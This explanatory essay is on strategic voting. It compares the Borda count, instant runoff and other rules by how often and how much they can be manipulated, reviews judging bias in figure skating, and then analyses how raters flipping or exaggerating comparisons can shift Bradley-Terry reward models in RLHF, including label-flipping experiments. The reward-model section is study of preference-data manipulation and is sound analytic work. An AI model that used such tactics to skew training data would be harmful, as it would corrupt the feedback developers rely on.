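| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
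| Plurality | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Borda count | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

With eleven candidates, the Borda count is safe only if three quarters of the voters share the same complete ranking. Instant runoff is safe however few voters share a ranking, as long as some do. Even a slight advantage gives candidate 1, who is first in the shared ranking, more than an average share of first places in every possible group of remaining candidates. Voters who lie to help a challenger cannot reduce that share while the challenger is still in the race, because everyone whose ballot counts for candidate 1 prefers candidate 1 to the challenger and so won't lie with them. Candidate 1 therefore never comes last.

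The model predicted the real results well. With five candidates, the order of the rules by threshold closely matched their order in both the Netflix and the FairVote data. The main exceptions were two ranking rules that don't appear in the table. In the Netflix data, the Borda count got worse as the number of films increased, as the model predicted.

This does not settle the disagreement between the two studies, because Durand's model leaves out rating rules. Extra candidates hurt the Borda count, so they would explain why ratings did even worse only if they hurt ratings more. The calculation above suggests that whether they do depends on how voters space their scores. The calculation also works for ratings, so if everyone's honest ratings ran in even steps from the top of the scale to the bottom, range voting would have the same threshold as the Borda count. If the voters with the shared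 ranking rated the top two candidates closer together than that, range voting would do worse.

How often a rule can be manipulated also depends on which preferences the researchers assume. If every ranking is equally likely, many rules are almost always manipulable in large electorates, so their frequencies barely differ. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing rules election by election. They called one rule more manipulable than another only if a single voter could manipulate it in every election where a single voter could manipulate the other. By this standard they could rank almost none of the rules they studied. Some elections are manipulable under plurality but not under the Borda count, and others the reverse, so any claim that one is manipulable more often assumes something about which elections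 are likely.

### What a single lie is worth

Berker and colleagues measure manipulability without assuming anything about how common different preferences are. They compare a voter's best lie with adding honest voters who share her preferences. Manipulation leverage is the number of added voters she needs, in the worst case, to get a result at least as good as her best lie would. A strategyproof rule has a leverage of zero.

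Their example has four candidates. With thirteen voters, the preferences are as follows.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 (the possible liar) | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |
| 5 | D, C, B, A |

The first voter's last choice, D, wins under both the Borda count and instant runoff. If she reports C, A, B, D, then C wins under both rules. Her lie has the same effect, but to match it she would need a very different number of extra copies of her honest ballot under each rule.

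Under the Borda count, D has 27 points and C has 26. Each extra ballot with the voter's honest ranking would give C one point and D none. One extra ballot would make a tie and two would make C win, so her lie is worth two extra honest votes.

Under instant runoff, A has only one first-place vote, hers, and is eliminated first. Her ballot then moves to B, C is eliminated next, and D beats B by 9 to 4. If she lies, her vote goes straight to C, which outlasts B and beats D by 7 to 6. Adding copies of her honest ballot doesn't reliably defeat D, because the copies count for A first. Once A has enough votes to stay in the race, her preference for C over D may never count, and D can still win if ties are broken in its favor. She needs twelve copies to be certain of a better result than D, because she and her copies then make up 13 of the 25 voters and A wins outright.

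Extra honest votes can sometimes do harm, so the definition requires that no larger number of copies gives a worse result than the lie. In another of their examples, with 27 voters and five candidates, instant runoff elects the voter's fourth choice if she votes honestly and her third if she lies. With two to six copies of her honest vote, her second choice wins. With 8 to 18 copies, her last choice wins, and she needs about 20 to elect her favourite.

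### How leverage grows

| Rule | Leverage with n voters and m candidates | 13 voters, 4 candidates | 1,001 voters, 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | m − 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plurality | (n − 1)/2, rounded up | 6 | 500 |
| Minimax | about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | about 9 | about 667 |
| Instant runoff | n − 1 | 12 | 1,000 |

The figure for the Borda count follows from the cap of m − 1 on the exaggeration ratio in a ranking. A voter who lies to make X beat W can gain X at most m − 2 points on W beyond what her honest ballot gives it. Each extra copy of her honest ballot gains X at least one point on W, so m − 2 copies help X against W at least as much as the lie does. If the copies help a third candidate overtake X, she must like that candidate even more than X.

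The other three rules elect any candidate whom more than half the voters put first. Berker and colleagues prove that every such rule has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2 when the number of voters, n, is odd, so its leverage must grow with the electorate. The Borda count avoids this bound only because it sometimes doesn't elect a majority's first choice, as in the earlier example where red beat blue.

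This difference also matters when every voter can either lie or cast extra copies of an honest vote. Under the Borda count, offering everyone m − 2 extra votes for telling the truth would make honesty at least as good as lying, whatever the others did. Under the majority-type rules, there may be no large enough offer. Suppose three voters rank the candidates A, B, C, then B, C, A, and then C, A, B. If each votes honestly and gets k extra votes, the winner is somebody's last choice. Say it is C, the first voter's last choice. If she gives up her copies and reports B, C, A, that ranking has k + 2 votes against k + 1 for C, A, B, so B wins and she is better off, however large k is.

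Berker and colleagues then prove that no other reasonable rule improves on the Borda count. If a rule treats all voters alike, allows every candidate to win some election, and keeps its leverage below some fixed limit however many people vote, that limit is at least m − 2. They found the proof through repeated exchanges with the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol and then substantially rewrote it for clarity.

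The last part of the proof arranges the m candidates in a circle and compares each candidate with the next. For each of these m contests, it builds a list of numbers showing how strongly each possible ranking favours one side. If K honest copies always make up for a lie, no ranking's number can be more than K + 1 times as large as that of another ranking favouring the same side. A geometric argument then shows that the m lists, suitably weighted, sum to zero. But a ranking that follows the circle from start to finish agrees with its direction in m − 1 contests and goes against it in only one. The ranking's number for that one contest must balance its numbers for all the others, which is possible only if K + 1 is at least m − 1.

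### Why frequency and leverage disagree

Instant runoff is the best rule by frequency and the Borda count is one of the worse ones, but the order reverses when they are compared by leverage in a large electorate. Both results are correct because frequency measures how often a whole group could succeed by lying, while leverage measures how much one voter could gain by lying in the worst case.

The German elections had three candidates, so a lie under the Borda count could shift the margin between the challenger and the winner by at most as much as one extra honest vote. If everyone who preferred the challenger lied together, the effect could be no greater than if each of them had voted honestly twice. This advantage is small for each person, but it was enough for the group to change the winner in 38% of these elections.

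Under instant runoff, a group could change the winner in only 2% of the elections. A lie usually achieves nothing, because the voters whose ballots keep the leader in the race don't want to help the challenger. When a lie does work, it changes who is eliminated at a critical moment, which honest votes for a weak favourite may be unable to do. The lie can then be worth almost as many votes as there are voters.

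For someone choosing a rule, frequency matters more than leverage if large groups of raters share an interest and can easily guess which lie to tell. Leverage matters more if raters act alone, know little about one another, and could realistically recruit a like-minded rater instead of lying.

### Ratings, groups and small panels

Berker and colleagues leave ratings for later work, but the argument used for the Borda count also applies to them. The leverage is again one less than the largest exaggeration ratio, so on M's whole-number scale a lie is worth at most five honest copies. In the five-rater example, M's false scores were worth four, compared with two for her false ranking. On a scale that allows decimals, neither the ratio nor the leverage has a limit. Raw ratings therefore do badly on both measures, because groups can easily manipulate them and a single lie can have great weight.

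The results also don't extend to groups. One way to include them would be to give every member of a group the same number of honest copies and ask how many it takes to do as well as the group's best joint lie. Under some Condorcet rules, sometimes no number of copies is enough, because copying people who agree about the challenger but disagree about everything else doesn't always produce a majority for anyone.

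The advantage of the Borda count also depends on having many more voters than candidates. Berker and colleagues point out that the opposite is common in AI evaluation, where a few evaluators or benchmarks may judge many models or outputs. With 20 evaluators and 100 models, a lie could be worth as many as 98 honest votes under the Borda count, compared with at most 10 under plurality and at most 19 under any rule that always elects a majority's first choice.

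## Figure skating's change from rankings to numeric scores

The voting studies worked out how people could have lied. Figure skating judges have a known reason to lie, because they come from national federations and often mark skaters from their own country. After a scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) replaced rankings with averaged numeric scores.

A judge who marks a compatriot generously may sincerely prefer the style of skating she grew up with, and even judges with no ties to any skater disagree with one another. Truchon (2004), in *Aggregation of Rankings in Figure Skating*, distinguishes bias, which is usually sincere, from insincere manipulation.

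### Marks that only ranked the skaters

For about a century, each judge gave every skater two marks from 0.0 to 6.0, one for technical merit and one for artistic impression. The International Skating Union (ISU) used these marks only to determine each judge's ranking of the skaters. Putting one skater 0.1 ahead of another had the same effect as putting her a full point ahead, so a judge gained nothing by exaggerating the gap.

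Until 1998, the skater with the best median rank won. If five of the nine judges on a panel ranked a skater first, she was certain to win, even if the other four ranked her last. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, notes that this rule protects the result from manipulation by a minority of judges but may encourage a majority to manipulate it. In 2002, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to place a Russian pair first.

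By then the ISU had changed the aggregation rule. From 1998 it ranked skaters by how many rivals each beat or tied in a majority vote of the judges, and used the Borda count to break ties. Five judges out of nine could still decide the comparison between two skaters.

When no skater had a clear majority, a single judge could sometimes change the winner. Truchon gives an example with five judges, in which judge 5 likes B best. The numbers are ranks, and judge 4 ties A with B.

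| Skater | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5, honest | Judge 5, lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If judge 5 is honest, A and B both have a median rank of 2. A wins the first tie-break because all five judges place her second or better, while only four place B that high. If judge 5 dishonestly ranks A fourth, both skaters have four such judges. The next tie-break adds up those four ranks, which gives 6 for both skaters. The last adds up all the ranks, and B wins with 9 to A's 10. The same lie works under the 1998 rule, where A and B tie in their direct contest and the Borda count decides.

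Truchon considers the median rule more prone to manipulation than the 1998 rule. He describes it as a series of approval votes, first on who deserves first place, then on who deserves second or better, and so on. Earlier work by Donald Saari had found that small groups can manipulate some votes of this kind especially often, whereas the Borda count comes close to minimising their chances. (Large groups are a different matter, as the survey data on the Borda count showed.)

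Under the 1998 rule, if the majorities put all the skaters in a clear order, a judge can gain only by creating a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Truchon found 19 cycles in the marks from 30 Olympic competitions, mostly among skaters in the middle of the field. He thinks the Kemeny rule, which picks the order that disagrees least with the judges' rankings, would be even harder to manipulate, partly because it takes so much computing. But he calls the overall comparison an open question, and he did not count how often each rule could be manipulated.

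### Averaging without the extremes

The ISU introduced the new system between 2002 and 2004. A technical panel, separate from the judges, identifies each jump, spin or lift, and this determines the element's base value. Up to nine judges then grade how well the skater performed each element, from −5 to +5 (originally −3 to +3). They also mark composition, presentation and skating skills, each out of 10. The ISU wants them to do this "without comparing each skater in relation to all others".

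For each element and component, a computer calculates a trimmed mean by dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest. Suppose nine judges mark skaters X and Y on one component, and judge 9 is loyal to X.

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9.00 | 9.25 | 9.00 | 9.25 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.25 | 9.75 | 9.50 |
| Y | 9.25 | 9.50 | 9.25 | 9.50 | 9.75 | 9.25 | 9.00 | 9.50 | 9.25 |

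These marks are honest, and five of the nine judges prefer Y. If judge 9 instead gives X the maximum of 10 and Y the minimum of 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Judge 9 honest | Judge 9 extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of rankings | Y, 5 to 4 | Y, 5 to 4 |
| Plain mean | Y, 9.36 to 9.33 | X, 9.39 to 8.36 |
| Trimmed mean | Y, 9.36 to 9.32 | X, 9.36 to 9.32 |

Trimming limits how far judge 9 can move the averages, but she still changes the winner. When she gives X a 10, the computer drops it and keeps judge 8's 9.75, which it would otherwise have dropped, so her 10 has the same effect as a 9.75. Any mark outside the range of the other eight counts as if it were at the nearest end of that range. Marks within that range each count for one seventh of the average, compared with one ninth in a plain mean, so trimming gives mild exaggeration slightly more weight. A judge can also repeat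 the exaggeration on every element and component.

A majority of five judges also has less control than it did under rankings, because the other four can outscore them if their preferences are stronger. Rater 3 outscored the other two raters this way in the report's first example.

### Did favouritism fall after the change?

The ISU also stopped disclosing which judge gave which mark, hoping to make secret deals harder to enforce. Researchers could then no longer compare a judge's marks with those of her colleagues. Zitzewitz instead compared the scores that the same skaters received with and without a judge from their own country on the panel, using this model:

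score = b × (1 if a compatriot is judging, otherwise 0) + skater effect + round effect + error

The skater effect measures how good a skater usually is, the round effect measures how generous that panel was, and b is the advantage of having a compatriot judge. Zitzewitz also controlled for skating at home or in the home region, and for the new system he estimated a separate effect for each skater in each season.

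| Period | Events | Average number of judges | Advantage, b | Standard error | b in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named judges, old marks | 16 | 8.4 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Anonymous judges, old marks | 23 | 11.1 | 0.064 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Anonymous judges, new scores | 107 | 10.2 | 0.612 | 0.215 | 0.051 |

The last column divides b by the spread of scores among skaters in the same round, which makes the two scoring systems comparable. The advantage rose by about 20%, or 0.011 marks, when the judges became anonymous. This increase is much smaller than either standard error, so it could easily be chance. After the format changed, the advantage stayed about the same relative to the spread of scores.

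The advantage of having a compatriot on the judging panel appeared only in the parts of the score that depend on judges' opinions. Base values did not rise when a compatriot was judging, which suggests that the skaters weren't simply performing better on those days.

In a 2006 study of the named judges, Zitzewitz attributed only 25–30% of the advantage to the compatriot's own marks. The rest came from the other judges, who also gave a skater higher marks when her country had a judge on the panel. Vote trading could explain this, but so could courtesy between colleagues.

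### Why these figures can't isolate the format

Comparing the two anonymous periods comes closest to a test of the format, but other things also changed between them. In the later period, base values and deductions, which the judges don't control, accounted for about half the variation in total scores. If the advantage in total scores stayed the same while the judges controlled less of the total, they may have become more biased in the part they did control.

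Panel size changed too. A larger panel reduces the influence of one judge's marks and makes them stand out more if they are out of line with the others. A computer also began discarding the marks of some judges at random, typically three out of twelve. Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* reports that the statistician John Emerson examined the short program at the 2006 European women's championship and found that only 50 of the 220 possible panels would have produced the same order of skaters.

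The two samples also had different mixes of events. Junior competitions, where Zitzewitz found less bias, made up nearly half of the new-format sample but only a quarter of the first. Reweighting the new sample to match the first sample's mix raised the estimated advantage from 0.612 to 0.768 points.

Zitzewitz used trimmed means of the judges' marks in all three periods, although the old system didn't decide results by averaging marks. His figures therefore measure how far the marks moved, not how often a compatriot judge changed a skater's placing, which would depend much more on the aggregation rule.

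### A sport that kept its format and changed the rule

Freeski halfpipe offers a cleaner comparison. Its judges have always given each run a single score from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, officials averaged all five judges' scores. They then switched to panels of six, occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores.

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analysed 29,383 scores from before and after the change. Before the change, judges scored their compatriots an average of 0.43 points higher than the other judges did in men's events and 0.58 points higher in women's. Afterwards, they scored them 0.10 points lower in men's events and 0.21 points higher in women's. With controls for the judge and the performance, the favouritism was statistically significant before the change and mostly insignificant after it.

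A judge could still help a compatriot by giving an extreme score, for the same reason judge 9 could. Krumer and colleagues suggest that judges held back out of concern for their reputations, because the published results now strike out the dropped scores and show who gave them. The larger panel may also have reduced favouritism, and so may an automatic alert for outlying scores that officials introduced a season later. The rating scale didn't change, so it can't have caused the drop.

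### Taste or strategy

The ISU ended anonymous judging in 2016, which made it possible to compare named judges again. *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) uses ten seasons of marks from 620 judges, covering 23,254 performances. On average, a judge's marks gave skaters from the judge's own country a higher total than the other judges' marks did. The difference was 1.73% of a score close to the season's best.

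Higher marks for compatriots don't by themselves show strategy, because judges may share their compatriots' taste or know their skating better. Liu and Shen looked for patterns that taste cannot explain. In competitions where a random draw set the starting order, judges gave compatriots a smaller bonus the later they skated. Taste wouldn't vary with a random draw, but strategy could, because a judge marking an early skater doesn't yet know how large a bonus it would take to affect the result. Liu and Shen estimate that at least a fifth of the average bonus comes from something other than taste or familiarity.

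Judges also marked down their compatriots' rivals, much as M lowered her score for B. In the second half of a competition, a judge lowered the score of a close rival who skated after the judge's compatriot by an average of 0.26%, but only if the compatriot still had a chance of a good placing. This penalty is much smaller than the bonus for a compatriot, but a skater usually faces several judges whose compatriots are her rivals. With three or four such judges in the second half, the penalties add up to 36–48% of one compatriot's bonus.

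Liu and Shen are less sure about vote trading. Once they controlled for the quality of the performance, the evidence that judges favour their colleagues' compatriots became much weaker.

The bonus has also fallen over time, from 2.43% in the first two seasons to 1.92% and then to 1.44% from 2021/22 onwards. The ISU used a trimmed mean throughout. The first fall followed the suspension of two judges for national bias, but the ISU widened the grading scale at the same time. The second fall coincided with closer reviews of judges' marks and another suspension, and the scale didn't change. Supervision may therefore have reduced favouritism without a change in format, although the timing doesn't prove it.

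### The 2026 Olympic ice dance

In February 2026, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the Olympic ice dance with 225.82 points, 1.43 more than Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States. Reuters' *ISU stands by ice dance scoring amid Olympic fan backlash* (2026) reported that the French judge had put the French couple ahead by nearly eight points in the free dance, the second half of the event. Nearly 17,000 people signed a petition for an investigation.

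The ISU said it had "full confidence in the scores given" and that judges on any panel normally differ. It pointed out that the system drops the highest and lowest scores for each element, and that a committee reviews the judging.

The official score sheet, ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), doesn't name the judges, but only one column of marks has a gap of that size. The marks in that column add up to 137.45 points for the French couple and 129.74 for the Americans, a difference of 7.71. The other eight columns range from 4.3 points in favour of the French to 4.1 in favour of the Americans, so the whole panel disagreed widely.

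Dropping extreme marks had little effect on this column because the large gap built up from many small differences. Of the column's 24 marks for the two couples, 23 lie within the range that the other judges gave for the same item. The exception is a 9.50 for the Americans' presentation, which every other judge marked at 9.75 or higher.

Without this judge's marks, and with the other eight judges' marks trimmed in the same way, the Americans would have won the free dance 135.43 to 135.34 instead of losing 134.67 to 135.64. A 7.71-point gap in one judge's marks therefore moved the margin by about 1.06 points.

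AP reported that the Americans would have won gold if the judge's score had been removed entirely. Removing it from the free dance alone would still have left the French couple ahead by 0.37 points, because they led by 0.46 after the first half, the rhythm dance. AP's claim can be right only if removing her rhythm dance marks, which also favoured the French couple, would have made up the difference.

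Before the reform, judges' marks served only to rank the couples. Under that rule, the Americans would have won the free dance by five judges to four with the same marks. One of those five judges had them ahead by only two or three hundredths of a point, and that judge's vote would have counted as much as the vote of the judge with the 7.71-point gap. The judges might have marked differently under the old rules, and a five-to-four vote would not prove that the Americans skated better.

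We can't tell from the marks why a judge gave them, because an honest preference for the French performance, an unconscious bias or a strategy could each have produced the same column. Liu and Shen warn against using even their ten seasons of estimates as evidence against individual judges, because the estimates are unstable for judges who appear rarely.

They instead used their estimates of average bias to simulate other panels that the ISU's draw could have produced for the 2026 Games. A different team won the ice dance title in 45–57% of the simulated draws, and a different skater won the women's title in 20–27%, depending on how they modelled honest disagreement. They also calculated that trimming removes only a small part of a typical judge's bias.

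The ISU has since appointed its first Head of Officials for figure skating. It also planned to discuss letting skaters contest judges' marks, according to Lenta.ru's *ISU рассмотрит возможность разрешить фигуристам оспаривать оценки судей* (2026). Liu and Shen recommend that, where possible, the ISU keep the leading skaters' federations off the judging panel, as it already does with the technical panel.

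## Flipped comparisons and the Bradley–Terry reward model

Skating judges all mark the same performances, so the ISU can average their marks. Raters in RLHF mostly compare different answers to different prompts, so developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to put the answers on one scale. A strategic rater who is asked only which answer is better can lie only by flipping comparisons, and the effect of a flip depends heavily on the comparisons around it.

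### How a comparison moves a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers convert a language model so that it outputs a single number, the reward r, for each prompt and answer. They then train this reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the log-likelihood:

sum over all comparisons of log σ(r of winner − r of loser), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

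Training raises this sum in small steps by following its gradient. If the current rewards give a comparison's recorded result a probability p, that comparison adds 1 − p to the gradient for the winner's reward and subtracts 1 − p from the gradient for the loser's. A comparison therefore has almost no effect when the rewards already predict its result, and the size of its contribution approaches a limit of 1 as the result becomes more surprising.

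Developers who fit rewards to numeric ratings, by contrast, commonly minimise the squared error, so each rating shifts the reward in proportion to its distance from the current reward. A rater can therefore shift the reward more by exaggerating a score.

The fit settles when the pushes on each answer cancel out, which happens when the answer's recorded wins equal the number the rewards predict. Flipping a comparison adds one win to one answer and takes one from the other, so the rewards have to move until the predictions match again. There is no limit to how far they may have to move, even though the push from a flip is limited.

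Suppose 100 raters compare answers X and Y. The fitted reward gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of X's votes to Y's. The table shows how the gap changes when one vote moves from X to Y.

| Votes for X and Y | Reward gap | Gap after one flip | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 90–10 | 2.20 | 2.09 | 0.11 |
| 95–5 | 2.94 | 2.75 | 0.19 |
| 99–1 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 0.70 |

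Every flip in the table changes X's share of the votes by one percentage point. With n votes and a share p for X, a flip changes the gap by roughly 1/(n × p × (1 − p)), which is large when n is small or the vote is lopsided. If Y's only supporter at 99–1 switched to X, the gap would have no finite value, because a larger gap would always fit a 100–0 vote better.

A large change in the gap doesn't always change what the trained system does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes an idealised form of RLHF in which training multiplies the system's original odds of giving X rather than Y by exp(β × gap), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose the original odds are even and β is 10. The flip at 50–50 cuts X's share of the two answers from 50% to 40%. The flip at 95–5 moves the gap almost five times as far, but X's share stays above 99.99%. With only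 two answers, a strategic rater therefore gains most from lying when the vote is close.

### Flips that affect a third answer

With more than two answers, the fit also uses indirect evidence, so a flipped vote can help an answer that wasn't in the comparison. Suppose A beat C in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beat C in 6 of 10, and nobody compared A with B. The fit gives A and B the same reward, 0.41 above C's. If one rater flips a vote from B to C, B's reward falls to the same level as C's, and the predicted chance that A beats B rises from 50% to 60%.

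A flip between A and C would have moved A by only 0.04, because A has ten times as many comparisons as B. New or rarely sampled answers are the easiest to move for the same reason. (This matters on public leaderboards too, where new AI systems start with few votes.)

More comparisons between A and B would reduce the effect. If raters compare each of the three pairs 100 times and every pair splits evenly, changing one vote from C to B moves the gap between B and C by 0.027 instead of 0.04. B also gains 0.013 on A. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires every item to be connected to every other through some chain of comparisons. When the only chain between two items runs through a handful of votes, those votes determine how the two items compare.

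Lopsided votes also matter more once there is a third answer. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, proved that a small change in one pair's probability can cause a much larger change in another's, especially when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In an example close to one in their paper, X beats Z in 99 of 100 comparisons, Y beats Z in 98 of 100, and nobody compares X with Y. The model gives X a 67% chance of beating Y. If one of X's wins is flipped, X and Y both have 98 wins, and the chance falls to 50%.

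The order of X and Y depends entirely on the three raters who disagreed with the rest about Z. A developer might miss this and think those 200 comparisons uninteresting, because nearly everyone agrees that Z is bad.

### Why the fit works like a Borda count

When raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards put the answers in order of total wins. The proof is short:

1. At the fit, each answer's recorded wins equal its predicted wins. With n comparisons per pair, the predicted wins of answer i are n times the sum of σ(r of i − r of j) over every other answer j.
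2. Add n/2 to both sides, as if each answer had also drawn with itself. The sum now runs over the same list of answers for everyone.
3. This sum rises as r of i rises. An answer with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the equation in the first step in 1929. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to raters who disagree and connected the fit to the Borda count, which here is an answer's average chance of winning against the alternatives. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. Fitting the model amounts to holding a vote among the raters, even if the developer thinks of the data as noisy measurements of one shared opinion.

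The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any reward to each answer. The proof also adds a small penalty for large rewards, because without one a best fit may not exist.

Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80% and would score an answer one point lower if it mentioned the grants, while the other 20% would score it six points higher. Mentioning the grants would raise the mean score by 0.4, but the answer that omits them would win 80% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to the scores by least squares would favour mentioning the grants, but one fitted to the comparisons would not.

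However, the minority wins under the mean only if the majority rates honestly. If the 80% exaggerated their one-point preference to two points, the mean would fall by 0.4 instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### What this implies for burying

The Bradley–Terry fit rewards burying because the Borda count does, as M's false answers about B showed in the five-rater example. Siththaranjan and colleagues also give another way to calculate the Borda count, as an answer's average percentile in the raters' own orderings. A rater can lower an answer only to the bottom of her ordering, however much she dislikes it. But with 1,000 possible answers, she can lie to put two answers 999 places apart when they are neighbours in her honest order. This limit on exaggeration therefore constrains raters much less when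 a reward model has to score everything a system might write than when they rank a short list.

No rater sees all those answers, so in practice a strategic rater would have to mark down a whole type of answer. Someone who wants fewer jokes could choose even a muddled answer over a joking one whenever she compares the two. The reward model might then learn to penalise jokes in answers she never saw.

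The result also depends on which answers are compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the Borda count behind the fit weights each rival by how often developers sample it. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. In the five-rater example, honest voting gave B 12 wins and A 11. If the developers added two paraphrases of C, and everyone judged them as they judged C, A would have 21 wins and B 20. A would win without anyone lying, because all five raters prefer A to C while only four prefer B to C. Each paraphrase would also give M another chance to vote against B.

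### Where the Borda result stops applying

Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to the same survey, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. M's lies would fail under this rule, as they would under a Condorcet rule, because B still wins every majority contest. Taking the majority first therefore removes her reason to lie in this case without changing the rating format.

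That step needs several raters per pair. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite earlier work showing that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each pair. But the majority is then whatever that evaluator reports, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds.

The link with the Borda count also fails when raters compare some pairs more often than others. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that when no set of rewards can reproduce the real preferences, the fit finds the closest match, weighting each pair by how often raters compared it. A strategic rater who can choose her pairs can therefore influence which disagreements count most.

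Dong and colleagues add a complication specific to reward models. Voting theory starts with a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model first converts each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then scores the representation. Two answers with the same representation must receive the same reward, so a lie about one affects the other equally.

A more detailed representation separates such answers but can expose cycles. In one example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. No set of rewards can match all three results. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward, so flipping a single comparison would put one of them ahead. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the best overall fit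 at an intermediate level of detail.

### Exaggerating by never wavering

A single comparison records only which answer a rater prefers, but repeated comparisons also seem to show how strongly. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose less consistently when two answers are closer in value. If a rater picks A over B seven times in ten, the fitted gap in value is 0.85, and if they pick A nine times in ten, it is 2.20. If they pick A all ten times, the model has no finite estimate of the gap.

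This lets a strategic rater exaggerate. If she would honestly choose A 70% of the time, she can choose it every time. Her lie is hard to spot because an honest rater with a slight but firm preference would answer the same way.

How much this achieves depends on the aggregation rule. Suppose she and four other raters each compare A and B ten times, and the others split their votes evenly. If developers pool the 50 answers, her honest 7–3 gives a total of 27–23 and a gap of 0.16. If she votes 10–0 instead, the total is 30–20 and the gap is 0.41. More comparisons per rater would not widen the gap, because she would still supply only a fifth of the votes.

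Some rules designed for strategic raters fit each rater's answers separately and then combine the results. If the rule averages the gaps between the two items' fitted scores, a rater who reports 10–0 has an unlimited gap that overwhelms everyone else's. A common repair adds half a win to each side, which turns her 10–0 into 10.5–0.5 and her gap into 3.04, four times the 0.76 she would get from honestly reporting 7–3. With 100 comparisons per rater, she could exaggerate about sixfold, so collecting more comparisons from each rater makes the problem worse. Taking the median of the five raters' gaps would leave her with no influence here, since the other four gaps are all zero.

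Graded comparisons let raters report how strong a preference is, with labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have used these labels. Meta's Llama 2 team tried requiring a larger gap, or margin, between the two responses' scores when the label was stronger. The HelpSteer2 researchers multiplied the loss, the quantity that training minimises, by up to three depending on the label. A third method treats each label as a probability, such as 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest.

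The size of the push shows how much a rater can gain by always choosing the strongest label. For two answers whose current rewards are equal, the formulas give these values:

| Method | Push from the strongest label | Push from the weakest label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| Loss multiplied by 3, 2 or 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Probabilities from 95% to 65% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 |

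Unlike the other two methods, the probability method also caps the gap a rater can create by giving A the strongest label every time. The cap is 2.94, the same gap a 95–5 vote produces.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick all these numbers by hand, with no model of how people choose labels. Their method learns from the data how large a gap each label stands for. If most raters exaggerated, the learned gap for "significantly better" should shrink to match. A lone exaggerator would still benefit, because the other raters' honest labels would determine the gap assigned to hers.

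### Experiments with flipped labels

Random flips shrink the reward gaps but usually don't change the order. If raters prefer one answer with probability p and a share ε of labels flips at random, that answer wins in the data with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With 16% of labels flipped, a 95–5 pair looks like 81–19, and the reward gap falls from 2.94 to 1.42. The preferred answer stays ahead until half the labels are flipped.

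In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found much the same in real reward models. Wu trained two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, with up to 50% of the labels swapped. The average gap in reward between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model puts in the right order, hardly changed at first, falling by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

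Wu then tested how well these reward models choose answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, a reward model trained on flipped labels picked the best, and one trained on unflipped labels scored the pick. The picks' advantage over random choice shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and disappeared at 50%. Every model trained on flipped labels still gave its own picks higher scores when it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

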